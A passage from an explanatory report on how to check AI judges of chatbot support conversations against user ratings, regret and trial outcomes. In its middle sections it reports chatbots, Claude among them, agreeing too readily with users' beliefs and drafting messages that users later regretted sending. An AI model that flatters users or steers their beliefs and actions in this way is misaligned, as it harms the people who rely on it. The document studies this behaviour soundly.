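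The judge and the clinicians are likely to make some of the same mistakes because both see only the transcript, as in Nadia's case, and adding more clinicians would not change that. Both may also favour longer and more polished replies, and part of their agreement would then reflect a shared taste in writing.

The therapy replies in the study by Kamber and colleagues may be an example. They came from sessions connected to a study that had found the therapy highly effective. Yet the professionals rated the therapists' replies 3.52 out of 7 and considered 38% of them consistent with the type of therapy being used; the judge's figure was 40%. Kamber and colleagues suggest that therapists rely on brief remarks and non-verbal communication, which support the client during a session but seem insubstantial in writing. GPT-5.2's replies may also have helped these clients even more, but the ratings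 can't show whether they would have, because no client received them.

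## Asking the users, at once and later

Users know things about a conversation that aren't in the transcript. Nadia knows how her sister usually behaves after a quarrel, whether the message the chatbot drafted sounded like something Nadia would write and, three weeks later, how her family took it. Researchers can turn that knowledge into a reference standard by asking users, but the verdict on the same conversation can depend on whom they ask, when they ask and what they ask about.

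### Whom, when and what

A simulated conversation has no real user to ask, so the alternative is to ask people with similar experience. OpenAI's MentalHealthBench, for which clinicians wrote the criteria, also drew on such a panel. According to Diario TI, the panel consisted of 44 adults from 16 countries who had used AI for emotional or mental health support, and they considered only non-acute conversations. MentalHealthBench concludes that the panel's views complement professional judgment but can't replace clinical and safety guidance.

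Someone who has fallen out with a sister may feel lectured by a reply that a clinician considers sound advice. But using a chatbot for support doesn't teach anyone which symptoms need urgent treatment. The German patients rated harmful replies as highly as the rest, which shows how easily readers miss such errors. If a user panel and clinicians disagree, the developer should find out what they disagree about, then give more weight to the panel on whether a reply feels condescending and to clinicians on whether it fails to address a danger.

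A panel that never considers emergencies provides no evidence on how users would judge replies in a crisis. Its members are also proxy raters, so nobody can ask them later how things turned out.

A user who has just closed the chat can report only a first reaction. A week later she has had time to reflect, but she knows more about the consequences only if she acted on the advice, so researchers need to ask whether she did.

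How a question is worded can matter as much as when it is asked. Suppose a researcher asks Nadia four questions as she closes the chat and again three weeks later.

| Question | At once | Three weeks later |
|---|---|---|
| Did you like how the chatbot talked to you? | Yes | Yes |
| Was it useful? | Yes | No |
| Do you regret anything you did because of it? | No | Yes, sending the message |
| Would you want a reply like that again? | Yes | Yes, but without the draft |

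Nadia still likes how the chatbot talked to her, because it was as kind as she remembers. If researchers followed up by asking only whether she liked it, they would record no change of mind.

### Approval and regret in conversations with Claude

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, from one week in December 2025. They looked for what they call disempowerment, in which a chatbot leads someone to hold less accurate beliefs, make value judgments that aren't really their own, or act against their values.

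A transcript rarely shows whether any of this has happened, so the researchers mostly rated the potential for it on four levels from none to severe. For beliefs, the rating is mild if a chatbot lets a minor factual error pass and severe if it confirms a delusion. For actions, the ratings range from none, when users keep control of their decisions, to severe, when they hand over many decisions in several parts of their lives.

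To define each level, the researchers had one model summarise and group real conversations. A researcher then rated examples proposed by another model until the boundaries between levels seemed clear. In the main analysis, a small model first discarded irrelevant conversations, such as coding help, which left about 110,000. Claude Opus 4.5 graded these for the three kinds of disempowerment and for four conditions that might make it more likely, such as the user being in crisis.

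This classifier is similar to a care judge, but the check on it was small. One person labelled 50 conversations on all seven scales, giving 350 ratings. Opus 4.5 chose the same level for 74% of them and was at most one level away for 96%. The 96% figure is less impressive than it sounds, because a classifier that always answered "mild" would be within one level of every rating except "severe". Because only one person labelled the conversations, we also can't tell how often a second person would have agreed.

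The table combines two samples. The rates come from the December week, and the approval results come from more than 500,000 conversations between late 2024 and late 2025 that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down.

| What the chatbot may distort | Severe potential | Signs that it had happened | Approval where potential was moderate or severe | Approval where there were signs that it had happened |
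|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 1 in 1,300 | 1 in 2,100 | Above average | Above average |
| Value judgments | 1 in 2,100 | None found | Above average | Below average |
| Actions | 1 in 6,000 | 1 in 5,600 | Above average | Below average |

The rates are rough, and Sharma and colleagues warn against reading them as precise. If the classifier wrongly marked one harmless conversation in 1,300 as severe for beliefs, it would produce the published figure even if there were no real cases, and a check on 50 conversations can't rule out an error rate that low. The rates may also be too low, because the first filter removed about 12% of the conversations in which the full classifier would have found moderate or severe potential. They also varied widely by topic, with moderate or severe potential in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle but under 1% of those about software.

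Approval was higher because users had usually asked for what they got. They asked questions such as "am I wrong?" or "what should I say?", received a firm answer or a finished script, and seldom pushed back. Claude most often risked distorting users' beliefs by agreeing too readily with what they already thought, which gave users who wanted agreement a reason to press thumbs-up.

Sharma and colleagues suggest that users' short-term preferences may conflict with their long-term interests, but allow that some people may have a lasting wish to defer to an AI, in which case those people's approval isn't a mistake. The data also can't show how the same users would have rated a more cautious reply.

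**Why approval fell after users acted.** In one group of about 50 cases, users sent partners, former partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted or coached them to write. Many then returned to the chat and said things like "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition". Nadia's case is similar, but she never went back to tell the chatbot.

The drop in approval was almost guaranteed, because the classifier recognised distorted actions largely by users' expressions of regret. Users who sent a drafted message and were glad they had would not be in the group it flagged. The study shows that some people regret acting on a chatbot's words, but it doesn't measure how common that regret is among those who act on them.

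The result for value judgments deserves the least weight because the researchers found no positive examples to test that classifier on. It flagged nothing in the December week, yet flagged enough in the feedback sample to produce an approval rate.

Distorted beliefs were the exception because most of these users still held the false belief and had no reason to regret anything. Someone who is sure that the neighbours are spying on them may give the chatbot a thumbs-up today and another in a month, and a judge that failed the conversation would be wrong by both ratings. The choice of signs also explains part of the high approval. The signs were statements such as "you've opened my eyes", sometimes followed by a confrontation or the end of a relationship, and people who say this are pleased with the chatbot almost by definition.

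The feedback data have other gaps. The sample includes only users who choose to press a button, and Anthropic expects their feedback to over-represent both very good and very bad conversations. Pressing the button also shares the full conversation with the company, which may deter people who discussed something private. Regret is visible only if the user returns to the same conversation and expresses it. The researchers therefore treat their rates of actual harm as a probable lower limit.

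They also tested whether a preference model, which predicts the replies people will prefer and is used in training, would favour disempowering replies. They generated 32 answers to each of 360 invented prompts designed to provoke such replies, then selected the answers that the model scored highest. This neither reduced the share of disempowering replies nor raised it substantially, even though users appeared to prefer such replies.

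### Asking the same person twice

Most users won't volunteer a change of mind, so researchers have to go back and ask. In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested BITE, a browser extension that automates this. When someone finishes a conversation with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini on one of nine topics, such as travel, homework or relationships, BITE opens a small window with five-point rating scales. It then checks the emails the user opens in Gmail. If one is on the same topic and shares enough words with the conversation, a second window shows the old exchange and collects new ratings. For example, a hotel confirmation could trigger this window after a chat about a trip.

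Eight people used BITE for two weeks. It captured 182 conversations, and they rated 71 of them twice, on average 44 hours apart. The table shows how the ratings changed.

| Quality rated | Raised | Lowered | Average change | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | 8 | 32 | −0.38 | 0.045 |
| Relevance | 18 | 36 | −0.32 | above 0.1 |
| Accuracy | 3 | 20 | −0.28 | above 0.1 |
| Clarity | 0 | 29 | −0.75 | 0.068 |
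| Harmfulness | 15 | 0 | +0.21 | 0.083 |

On average, every rating changed for the worse, including harmfulness, where a higher score is worse. The interviews suggest some reasons. One participant relied on ChatGPT's description of a workplace policy and repeated it to colleagues with complete confidence, until one of them explained that the employer had repealed the policy. That conversation lowered the participant's trust in the answer, and someone reading only the ChatGPT transcript would not have known about it.

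Still, these results are weak evidence. Only the change in trust had a p-value below 0.05, and with five independent tests there is a 23% chance of at least one such result even if nothing had changed. The p-values also don't fit a test on 71 separate pairs. If 29 independent revisions to the clarity ratings had all gone in the same direction, the p-value would be far below 0.001. The published values make more sense if the researchers first averaged each person's ratings. That would be the right approach, but it would leave at most eight data points.

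About 69% of the captured use was for homework, and relationship advice was rare, so the study provides almost no evidence about care. It also had no comparison group that rated conversations twice without a triggering event, and high first ratings tend to fall when people rate again, whatever has happened in between. The repeated surveys may also have had an effect, as one participant said the surveys had made them more aware of how readily chatbots agree with people. Gebreegziabher and colleagues call the findings exploratory, but the study does show that people will rate a conversation again two days later and can often explain why they changed their minds.

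### When the chatbot changes what users want

A later judgment is a poor check on a chatbot if using the chatbot has changed the user's standards. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) asked people to recall a recent emotional experience and choose whether to discuss it with an AI or a human stranger. The researchers then randomly assigned them to an AI or a human for a five-minute text conversation, regardless of their choice. Afterwards, 70.1% of those who had talked to an AI said they would choose an AI next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a human.

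Most of that gap seems to come from the human conversations. In the published counts, 68% of the AI group had picked an AI at the start, so their preference hardly moved. In the human group, the share choosing an AI fell from 62% to 45.5%. The comparison is approximate because the first question was about an experience participants had recalled and the second was about a future one.

A 28-day trial by the same team, run with OpenAI, is better evidence of a shift towards AI. The researchers randomly assigned 981 participants a type of topic to discuss with ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. Among those assigned personal topics, the share who would choose AI for discussing personal matters rose from 31.6% to 43.2%, while the share who would choose a human fell from 82.6% to 72.3% (participants could choose both). Neither share changed much among those assigned non-personal topics.

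Participants were also more likely to choose AI at the end if ChatGPT had often validated their feelings. An increase of one standard deviation in validation was associated with nearly double the odds of choosing AI. Validation may not have caused this, since people who were warming to AI may have told it more about their feelings. But a judge with a rubric that rewards validation could still agree well with users' answers to "Would you want this again?", whether or not the validation helped them.

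In the five-minute conversations, participants rated the AI above a human only if they had wanted to talk to an AI. An AI judge rated the AI's replies equally empathic whether or not the participant had wanted one. The difference in users' ratings came from a preference they held before the conversation, so a judge that reads only the transcript can't reproduce it.

Familiarity can also raise ratings. Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, had 992 people discuss relationship advice with an AI for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. With each session, participants found the AI slightly more useful and competent and felt closer to it, but they didn't find its replies more appropriate. Those who used either of two versions of the AI ended the study less comfortable asking friends, acquaintances and experts for advice. Those who used the third version, which tailored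 its replies using a survey, stayed about as comfortable asking friends and experts. Every group used an AI, so the study can't show that AI use caused the drop.

Wanting and liking can even move in opposite directions. Gausen's (2025) talk *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans* described a month-long randomised trial by the UK AI Security Institute with 3,500 people. The researchers varied how strongly the AI systems sought a relationship with the user. Over the month, people sought AI companionship more while enjoying it less, and they became most attached to systems that sought a relationship moderately. A developer would therefore reach opposite conclusions about whether the chatbot was improving, depending on whether they asked users if they wanted to continue or if they had enjoyed it.

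Researchers can avoid part of this problem by asking about a particular conversation and its outcome rather than about the chatbot in general. Nadia may have grown fond of the chatbot over three weeks and still think it should have told her to wait.

### For and against the later judgment

When Nadia judges the message later, she takes her sister's reaction into account, and the judgment is hers to make. Whether the message was too harsh depends partly on what she wants from her sister, and Sharma and colleagues argue that people have to discover their values for themselves. If four clinicians thought the message was reasonable and Nadia thought it wasn't like her, it would be hard to justify choosing their view over hers.

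One objection is that people tend to believe, in hindsight, that they could have predicted what happened, so Nadia may blame the chatbot for missing a risk that she didn't see either. Gebreegziabher and colleagues list hindsight as one possible explanation for their participants' revisions. To help with this, researchers can record what users expect at the time and compare later complaints with that record.

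Luck is harder to deal with. Suppose 100 users each send a relative a similar angry message drafted by a chatbot. In 70 cases the relative apologises and the user is grateful, and in 30 the relative breaks off contact and the user regrets sending it. Because the transcripts look alike, a judge has to give them all the same verdict, which agrees with 70 users if it passes them and only 30 if it fails them. Measuring agreement with individual users therefore favours a judge that passes the messages, even though three in ten users lost a relationship by sending them.

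Luck affects each user's later judgment, which is a reason to compare rates of regret between kinds of reply rather than treat any one judgment as the correct verdict on a conversation. Luck evens out in these rates as long as the users who receive each kind of reply are otherwise similar. If only 10 in 100 users regret the result when the chatbot suggests waiting until morning, fewer than after the other reply, then suggesting the wait is probably better, and a good judge should grade it higher.

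Participants also drop out. Shi and colleagues enrolled 2,539 people in their 28-day trial and analysed 981, after some withdrew and others missed too many tasks or surveys. Dropout would probably be higher outside a paid study. People who blame a chatbot may have stopped using it and never see the follow-up question, while those most attached to it keep answering. Alternatively, angry users may be more likely to reply than contented ones. Without data on the people who didn't answer, researchers can't tell which way the result is biased.

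The objection about changed tastes doesn't always hold, because people's preferences can change for good reasons. In the five-minute conversations, people who had first chosen a human thought more highly of AI support after trying it. They may have learned that it was better than they expected. The shift is more worrying when people are enjoying the chatbot less or becoming reluctant to talk to anyone else. Researchers won't detect those problems by asking about satisfaction, so they have to ask about them directly or use questionnaires on symptoms and wellbeing.

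Users' later judgment is generally a better reference than an immediate thumbs-up when they can see the result of what they did, as they can after sending a message to a relative. If the chatbot confirmed a false belief, the later judgment may be no better, and someone else has to check the facts.

### Scoring a judge against both ratings

A team that wants to use both ratings can collect them as follows.

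1. Choose conversations at random from users who have agreed to take part, whether or not they pressed a feedback button, and have the judge grade them without access to any ratings.
2. Ask each user straight away whether the conversation was good for them, what they plan to do next and what they expect to happen.
3. Ask the first question again after a fixed interval, such as three weeks. Show the user the conversation, since people forget what they asked, but not their earlier answer. Ask whether they acted on the advice, what happened and why their view has changed, if it has.
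4. Sort the conversations by the two answers and calculate how often the judge failed each group.

In an invented example, the team asks 1,000 users and 400 answer both times.

| User's view at once | User's view later | Conversations | Failed by the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Good | 280 | 28 (10%) |
| Good | Bad | 60 | 12 (20%) |
| Bad | Good | 20 | 12 (60%) |
| Bad | Bad | 40 | 28 (70%) |

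The judge agrees with the immediate rating on 340 of the 400 conversations (85%, kappa 0.48) and with the later rating on 300 (75%, kappa 0.29). It mostly detects displeasure that users have already expressed. It fails 70% of the conversations that users disliked both times, but only 20% of those they liked at first and later regretted.

A developer who already collects thumbs-up ratings needs to know what the judge adds to them. Users approved of 340 conversations at first and later changed their minds about 60 (18%). The judge failed 40 of the 340, and users changed their minds about 12 of those (30%). That increase might justify having a person read a failed conversation, but not blocking the reply. Even this small gain is uncertain, because the judge's 20% fail rate on conversations users changed their minds about comes from only 60 conversations. Its 95% interval runs from about 12%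 to 32%, so the rate may hardly differ from the 10% for conversations users still approved of.

Of the users who answered both times, 25% gave a bad rating in the end, but 600 others didn't answer both times. If all 600 would have given a good rating, the true figure is 10%, and if all would have given a bad one, it is 70%. The team can narrow this range by choosing 100 of them at random and trying hard to reach them, such as by phone or with a payment. The judge also graded these users' conversations, so the team can check whether it failed a similar share of them as it did for the users who answered.

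The users' explanations help decide which of the 48 missed regrets count as errors. Two readers who don't know the judge's verdicts can sort the regrets by whether the transcript gave any grounds for concern. In Nadia's case it did, because the chatbot never suggested waiting. If another user regrets a friendly message because it happened to arrive on the day of a funeral, the judge made no error. The team should also compare users who acted on the advice with those who didn't. If ratings fell equally in both groups, the consequences of the advice probably didn't cause the drop.

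The team can test whether a judge can compare chatbots by randomly assigning users to one of two chatbots and collecting the same ratings for each. Suppose users later withdraw 18% of their initial approvals for one chatbot and 9% for the other. A judge that gives the first chatbot lower grades ranks the two correctly by that measure, even if it can't predict which users will change their minds.

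## Measuring what happens to users afterwards

Nadia can say whether she regrets her message, but not whether the chatbot left her more depressed than she would otherwise have been, because nobody can observe how the same three weeks would have gone without the conversation. Researchers estimate a chatbot's effect by measuring users before and after they talk to it and comparing them with similar people who did something else.

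### From a questionnaire to an effect

Most chatbot trials measure outcomes with short questionnaires. Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, used three common ones:

| Questionnaire | Subject | Questions | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient Health Questionnaire (PHQ-9) | Depression | 9, scored 0 to 3 | 0 to 27, higher is worse |
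| Generalized Anxiety Disorder scale (GAD-7) | Anxiety | 7, scored 0 to 3 | 0 to 21, higher is worse |
| World Health Organization index (WHO-5) | Wellbeing | 5, scored 0 to 5 | 0 to 25, higher is better |

All three cover the past two weeks, so a follow-up one week after a conversation also includes the week before the conversation. Some studies use the PHQ-2 and GAD-2, which have two questions each and are scored from 0 to 6.

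Suppose 100 people start using a chatbot with an average PHQ-9 score of 12, and four weeks later the average is 9. The chatbot may have helped, but people often look for help when they feel at their worst, and many would have improved anyway. *Functional outcomes and naturalistic engagement with a purpose-built conversational AI* (Van Swearingen, Hull and Sarma, 2026) measured how users of Ash, a mental-health chatbot, changed over their first four weeks. Before-and-after measurements like these can't separate the chatbot's effect from a recovery already under way. Some of the researchers work for the company behind Ash.

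Now suppose another 100 people don't use the chatbot, and their average falls from 12 to 10. The estimated effect of the chatbot is then 1 point, not 3. This comparison is fair only if the two groups were alike to begin with. Random assignment is the best way to make them alike, because the groups then differ only by luck, even in things nobody measured, such as how determined people are to change.

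An average effect of 1 point could mean that every user improved by 1 point, which few of them would notice, or that one in ten improved by 10 points while the rest stayed the same. An average of zero can hide people who got much worse if others got much better. Researchers therefore also count the people whose scores changed enough to matter clinically. On the PHQ-2, they may count everyone who moves from below 3 into the clinical range of 3 or more, or everyone whose score rises by at least 2 points. Someone who goes from 2 to 3 meets only the first criterion, and someone who goes from 0 to 2 meets only the second.

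### Twenty minutes of advice from GPT-4o

*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung et al., 2025) reports a trial that used a safety judge and also measured outcomes. The researchers, mostly from the UK AI Security Institute, recruited 2,302 adults broadly representative of the UK population. Each participant chose health, careers or relationships, answered questions about that part of their life, and then talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes.

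The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of nine conditions. In eight, participants discussed a personal problem with GPT-4o, and the conditions varied in whether the model's instructions stressed safety, whether they asked for specific steps or general advice, and whether they included the participant's personal details. In the ninth, about 256 people talked about a hobby or interest. Participants filled in questionnaires before and straight after the conversation, and about 95% returned to fill in another two to three weeks later.

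Of the people who discussed a personal problem, 75.6% later reported following GPT-4o's advice. In the hobby group, which also received suggestions from GPT-4o, 59.5% reported following them. Participants followed high-stakes advice about as often as trivial advice. These figures are self-reported, and some participants may have said what they thought the researchers wanted to hear.

The researchers measured wellbeing by combining 90 questions about mood, symptoms, work and social life into one score, expressed roughly in standard deviations. Straight after the conversation, the advice group scored 0.09 lower than the hobby group (95% interval 0.03 to 0.15 lower). At the follow-up, it scored 0.02 lower (interval 0.07 lower to 0.04 higher). People whose advice drew on personal details scored slightly higher than those whose advice didn't, but no higher than the hobby group.

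That interval is narrow enough to rule out all but a very small average benefit of the advice over the hobby chat. It doesn't show that talking to GPT-4o had no effect, because no group went without a conversation. Both kinds of conversation could have helped equally, although wellbeing in both groups had returned roughly to its starting level.

Among people who received personal advice, those who followed it had improved 0.11 more by the follow-up than those who didn't. In the hobby group, people who followed suggestions also improved more, by 0.17, so the first difference isn't good evidence that the personal advice worked. People who act on suggestions may be readier to change, or readier to report good news. Without the hobby group, a researcher might have concluded that the advice caused the improvement.

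About 6% to 8% of participants in each condition got clinically worse on the depression or anxiety questions, with similar rates for advice and hobbies. Without the hobby group, GPT-4o would have appeared to harm about one person in 14. However, the trial is much less informative about individuals than about averages. The hobby group had only 256 people, so the difference between the two rates has a margin of error of about 3 percentage points, and advice could have made an extra 2 people in 100 worse without the trial detecting it.

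There are several possible reasons why advice that people followed didn't improve their wellbeing. Twenty minutes is short, and a human adviser might have had no lasting effect either. Most participants had fairly ordinary problems, and some, such as a stalled career, rarely improve in three weeks. The wellbeing score may also have been hard to change, since participants' scores at any two of the three time points correlated at 0.89 or more.

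### The harm classifier in the same trial

A care judge checked each GPT-4o reply before the participant saw it. If the judge classified a reply as potentially harmful, the system discarded it and generated another. The researchers later reviewed the flagged replies by hand and judged that 0.09% of all GPT-4o replies contained potentially harmful advice. Without the filter, 22 of the 2,302 participants would have seen at least one such reply.

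To build the classifier, the team had a language model write about 6,700 pieces of advice at every level of harm from 0 (safe) to 4 (severely harmful). Clinicians, career coaches and relationship counsellors graded the advice, usually with two graders for each example. Agreement was poor, with kappas from 0.11 for mental health to 0.35 for medical advice. The team therefore excluded the grades of those who agreed least with the others, and removed the examples on which the remaining grades differed most. It then trained Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, to predict the final grades.

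The classifier chose the correct one of the five levels 70% of the time. The trial only required distinguishing safe from harmful, so the team trained another version on levels 0 and 1 against levels 3 and 4, leaving out level 2. That version was 96% accurate on 440 test examples, half of them harmful. These were clear cases, because the team had removed the middle level and the examples on which the professionals disagreed. GPT-4o scored 93% without any training on the grades, which also suggests that the test was fairly easy.

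The difficult cases recur in real conversations. The reviewers read only the replies the classifier had flagged, so the 0.09% leaves out any harmful replies the classifier missed. If it caught half of all harmful replies, the true rate would be 0.18%. This is still low, but the estimate depends partly on a judge that nobody had tested on real conversations.

The trial shows that people can act on advice that has passed a safety judge and benefit no more than they would from a chat about hobbies. The judge's verdict could still be right, because the judge, like the VERA-MH benchmark, assesses harm rather than benefit.

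The trial can't show whether the flagged replies would have hurt anyone, because no participant received them. Withholding them was ethically right, but it left the classifier's most important verdicts untested against outcomes. The results also apply to GPT-4o with a filter that ordinary users didn't have.

### How the comparison group changes the conclusion

Three other studies each compared a chatbot with two alternatives. Kuta and colleagues assigned 147 adults to a therapy chatbot, ordinary ChatGPT, or no intervention for three weeks. In *A random human peer is better than a highly supportive chatbot*, Li (2025) had 296 first-year university students spend two weeks texting a supportive chatbot, texting a student they didn't know, or writing a short journal entry each day.

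Gausen's talk used the third study, *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), to contrast wanting AI companionship with enjoying it. The study had 2,028 UK adults talk to an AI every weekday for four weeks, about either emotional matters or politics. Another 1,506 people had a single conversation at the start of the month.

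| Chatbot use and outcome | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy chatbot, depression (Kuta and colleagues) | No intervention | Better by 0.47 standard deviations |
| | ChatGPT | No significant difference |
| Supportive chatbot, loneliness (Li) | A short daily journal | No better |
| | Texting another student | Worse |
| Emotional conversations, emotional health (Kirk and colleagues) | A single conversation | No significant difference |
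| | Political conversations | Worse by 0.06 standard deviations |

The maker of the therapy chatbot could truthfully advertise that it reduces depression, but a health service deciding whether to pay for it would care more that ChatGPT did about as well. The groups were small, though, and the comparison with ChatGPT has a margin of error of about 0.4 standard deviations, so either chatbot could still be usefully better than the other. Participants also knew which group they were in, so those who received nothing may have rated their mood lower out of disappointment. On a second depression questionnaire, neither chatbot did significantly better than no intervention.

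In Kirk and colleagues' study, whether emotional conversations look harmful depends on the comparison group. People who discussed their feelings ended the month in slightly worse emotional health than people who discussed politics, but their emotional health didn't differ significantly from that of people who had barely used the AI. The researchers suggest that emotional conversations took up time people could have spent on something better, rather than making them worse. This interpretation is less secure than the rest of the study because the researchers didn't randomly assign people to one conversation or a month of them.

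Li's result is a problem for anyone who validates a judge by its empathy ratings. According to the University of British Columbia's news release *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026), the chatbot expressed more empathy than the human partners, yet only the students who texted another student became less lonely. A judge grading those transcripts for empathy would probably have scored the chatbot conversations higher, even though they did less for loneliness. Li suggests that people also need a chance to give support, and a chatbot doesn't need any.

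**Waiting lists.** Many trials compare chatbot users with a waiting-list group that gets access after the study. Cachia, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AI for Proactive Mental Health*, tested Flourish, an app that combines a chatbot with exercises such as journaling, on 486 students at three US institutions over six weeks. Students with the app reported more positive feelings and a stronger sense of belonging than those on the waiting list, but the app had no significant effect on depression, anxiety or stress.

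The Flourish results show that even a waiting list is useful as a comparison group. Loneliness fell in both groups, so without the waiting list, the whole drop would have been attributed to the app, when part of it came with settling into the semester. Mindfulness stayed level among students with the app and fell among those without it, so a before-and-after study of app users would have missed a possible benefit.

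But a comparison with a waiting list can't separate the chatbot's effect from the effects of attention, the exercises or the expectation of feeling better, as Cachia and colleagues acknowledge. Three of the researchers also have ties to the company that makes the app. The effects were small, and none of the 11 trends in the main results table would remain significant after a strict correction for the number of tests.

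In *Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment*, Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau compared Therabot, a chatbot they had trained on expert-written therapy dialogues, with a waiting list. Their 210 participants had depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. Symptoms fell significantly more with Therabot than on the waiting list after both four and eight weeks. This is stronger evidence of benefit than the other trials offer. The result may differ from the one for GPT-4o because the participants had more room to improve, Therabot was built for treatment, and people used it for about six hours on average rather than 20 minutes.

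Dartmouth's *Nicholas Jacobson Recognized for Foundational Therabot Trial* (2026) reports the trial's best-known figures, average reductions of 51% in depressive symptoms and 31% in anxiety among Therabot users. If the waiting-list group also improved, Therabot accounts for only part of those reductions. Staff also stepped in 15 times over safety concerns, such as suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct inappropriate replies, so the results are for a chatbot supervised by people.

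*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the main results of the 28-day trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab that Shi and colleagues used for their data on preferences for AI support. One group discussed personal topics, another non-personal topics and a third anything they liked, using either text or one of two voice modes. By the end, participants were slightly less lonely but also socialised slightly less. Because the trial had no group without a chatbot, Fang and colleagues can't say whether ChatGPT caused either change, and they mention holidays and the season as other possible explanations.

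The trial can compare topics and modes with one another. People assigned personal topics ended slightly lonelier than those who chose their own, but less emotionally dependent on the chatbot. Even these comparisons don't rely purely on random assignment, because the analysis adjusts for how long people used ChatGPT, which depended on the mode and topic they were given.

The most discussed finding is that people who used ChatGPT more each day were lonelier, socialised less and were more dependent on it. Nobody assigned them to use it more, so although heavy use may cause loneliness, people who are becoming lonely may also turn to a chatbot more often.

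*Safety and User Experience*, a two-week trial, compared two nearly identical versions of the therapy chatbot Woebot, one with generative AI and one that followed fixed rules. This comparison isolates what generative AI adds, but it can't show whether either version is better than nothing.

*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a 21-day trial in which 183 people either chatted with an AI companion or played word games each day. The companion had no overall effect on loneliness or social health. Four weeks later, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the companion, which shows why it is useful to measure dependence on an unrelated activity as well as on the chatbot.

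Pooling trials doesn't remove these differences. *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots* (Yuan, Dong and colleagues, 2026) combined ten trials with 1,301 participants and found a moderate benefit for depression (0.40 standard deviations) but none for anxiety. The comparison groups received anything from an e-book to a place on a waiting list. Only two of the ten chatbots were generative, so the result mostly applies to older technology. Another meta-analysis, *The Effectiveness of AI Chatbots in Alleviating Mental Distress*, found a similar pooled benefit for depression among young people (0.43), but the estimate for generative chatbots was too imprecise to be statistically significant.

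A developer validating a judge should choose a comparison group that matches the decision the judge will inform. If the developer will use the judge to choose between two chatbots, the most useful trial assigns people to one or the other. If a company wants to claim that highly graded conversations are good for people, it needs a comparison group that doesn't use the chatbot.

### Happier straight after the conversation

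Asking users how they feel as soon as they finish is faster and less expensive than waiting weeks for results. In *Increasing happiness through conversations with artificial intelligence*, Heffner, Qin and colleagues (2025) had 334 people talk to a chatbot and 193 write journal entries about the same topics. Participants rated their happiness from 0 to 100 immediately afterwards. The chatbot group was happier on nine of the 12 topics, and the difference was largest for painful ones such as guilt and depression.

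The comparison somewhat favoured the chatbot. Its users had about five minutes on each topic, while the journal writers had one minute and wrote 12 words on average. Journaling that brief is unlikely to help people work through a problem. The researchers also didn't follow up with participants later.

Studies that followed up with users suggest that the improvement in mood seldom lasts. The students in Li's trial felt less negative after talking to the chatbot than after journaling, but were no less lonely two weeks later. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, people's mood after each conversation was 2.5 points out of 100 better with versions of the AI that sought a relationship with the user than with versions that avoided one, but this advantage shrank over the month. After four weeks, the relationship-seeking versions had made no detectable difference to emotional or social health.

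Mood straight after a conversation is therefore a weak surrogate, a quick stand-in for an outcome that is slow or expensive to observe. It can also suggest a harm that doesn't last. In the trial by Luettgau and colleagues, people felt worse after discussing a personal problem than after discussing a hobby, but the difference had gone by the follow-up. A judge validated on immediate mood might give higher scores to chatbots that steer users away from their problems.

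Relief can be worth having for its own sake, as defenders of perceived empathy argue, but it would be a mistake to report an evening's relief as an improvement in mental health.

### What the questionnaires miss

Most of these trials lasted two to eight weeks, which is too short to detect effects that develop over years, such as fading friendships. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed users of Character.AI, a service for talking to AI characters, for about a year. Sustained companionship with AI predicted lower wellbeing, apparently because people spent less time with other humans. However, only 439 of the 1,182 participants completed the second survey, and a statistical correction for dropout can't fully make up for the missing answers. Participants also chose how much to use the service. A year-long randomised trial would avoid that problem, but few people would agree to give up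 chatbots for that long.

Average outcomes can hide harm to a small number of users, and the users at most risk may be far from typical. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) analysed more than 3 million ChatGPT conversations and found that a small number of users accounted for a disproportionate share of the emotional ones. If a chatbot harms one user in 500, a trial of 1,000 people will probably include only one or two such users, and their scores will barely affect the average.

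A wellbeing questionnaire can miss changes that none of its questions cover, such as a quarrel like Nadia's, and its score can fall for a while after good advice. Someone who leaves a controlling partner on a chatbot's advice may be lonely and anxious three weeks later, even though leaving was the right decision. A person who learns that a comforting belief is false may feel worse. A judge trained to predict questionnaire scores would mark down both conversations.

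Researchers can measure more than symptoms. Van Swearingen and colleagues looked at day-to-day functioning and monitored for inflated self-perception, which a flattering chatbot could cause and which might even raise a wellbeing score. Kirk and colleagues looked for people who wanted the AI more while liking it less. They estimated that one more person would show this pattern for every 23 who used a relationship-seeking AI instead of a relationship-avoiding one. The questionnaires on emotional and social health showed no difference between these versions.

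Each added outcome measure raises the chance of a false positive, so researchers usually name one or two main outcomes before collecting data and treat findings on the rest as hypotheses for later studies.

### How many users it takes to rule out a rare harm

Suppose a trial follows *n* users and none of them suffers a particular harm, such as a suicide attempt prompted by a chatbot. The true rate could still be above zero, because the trial may have been lucky. If each user has the same independent probability *p* of being harmed, the chance of seeing no harm at all is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

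(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

*p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

The last step works because ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p* when *p* is small. Statisticians call the result the rule of three.

| Users followed, with no harm seen | Highest rate still plausible |
|---|---|
| 100 | 3 in 100 |
| 2,302 | about 1 in 770 |
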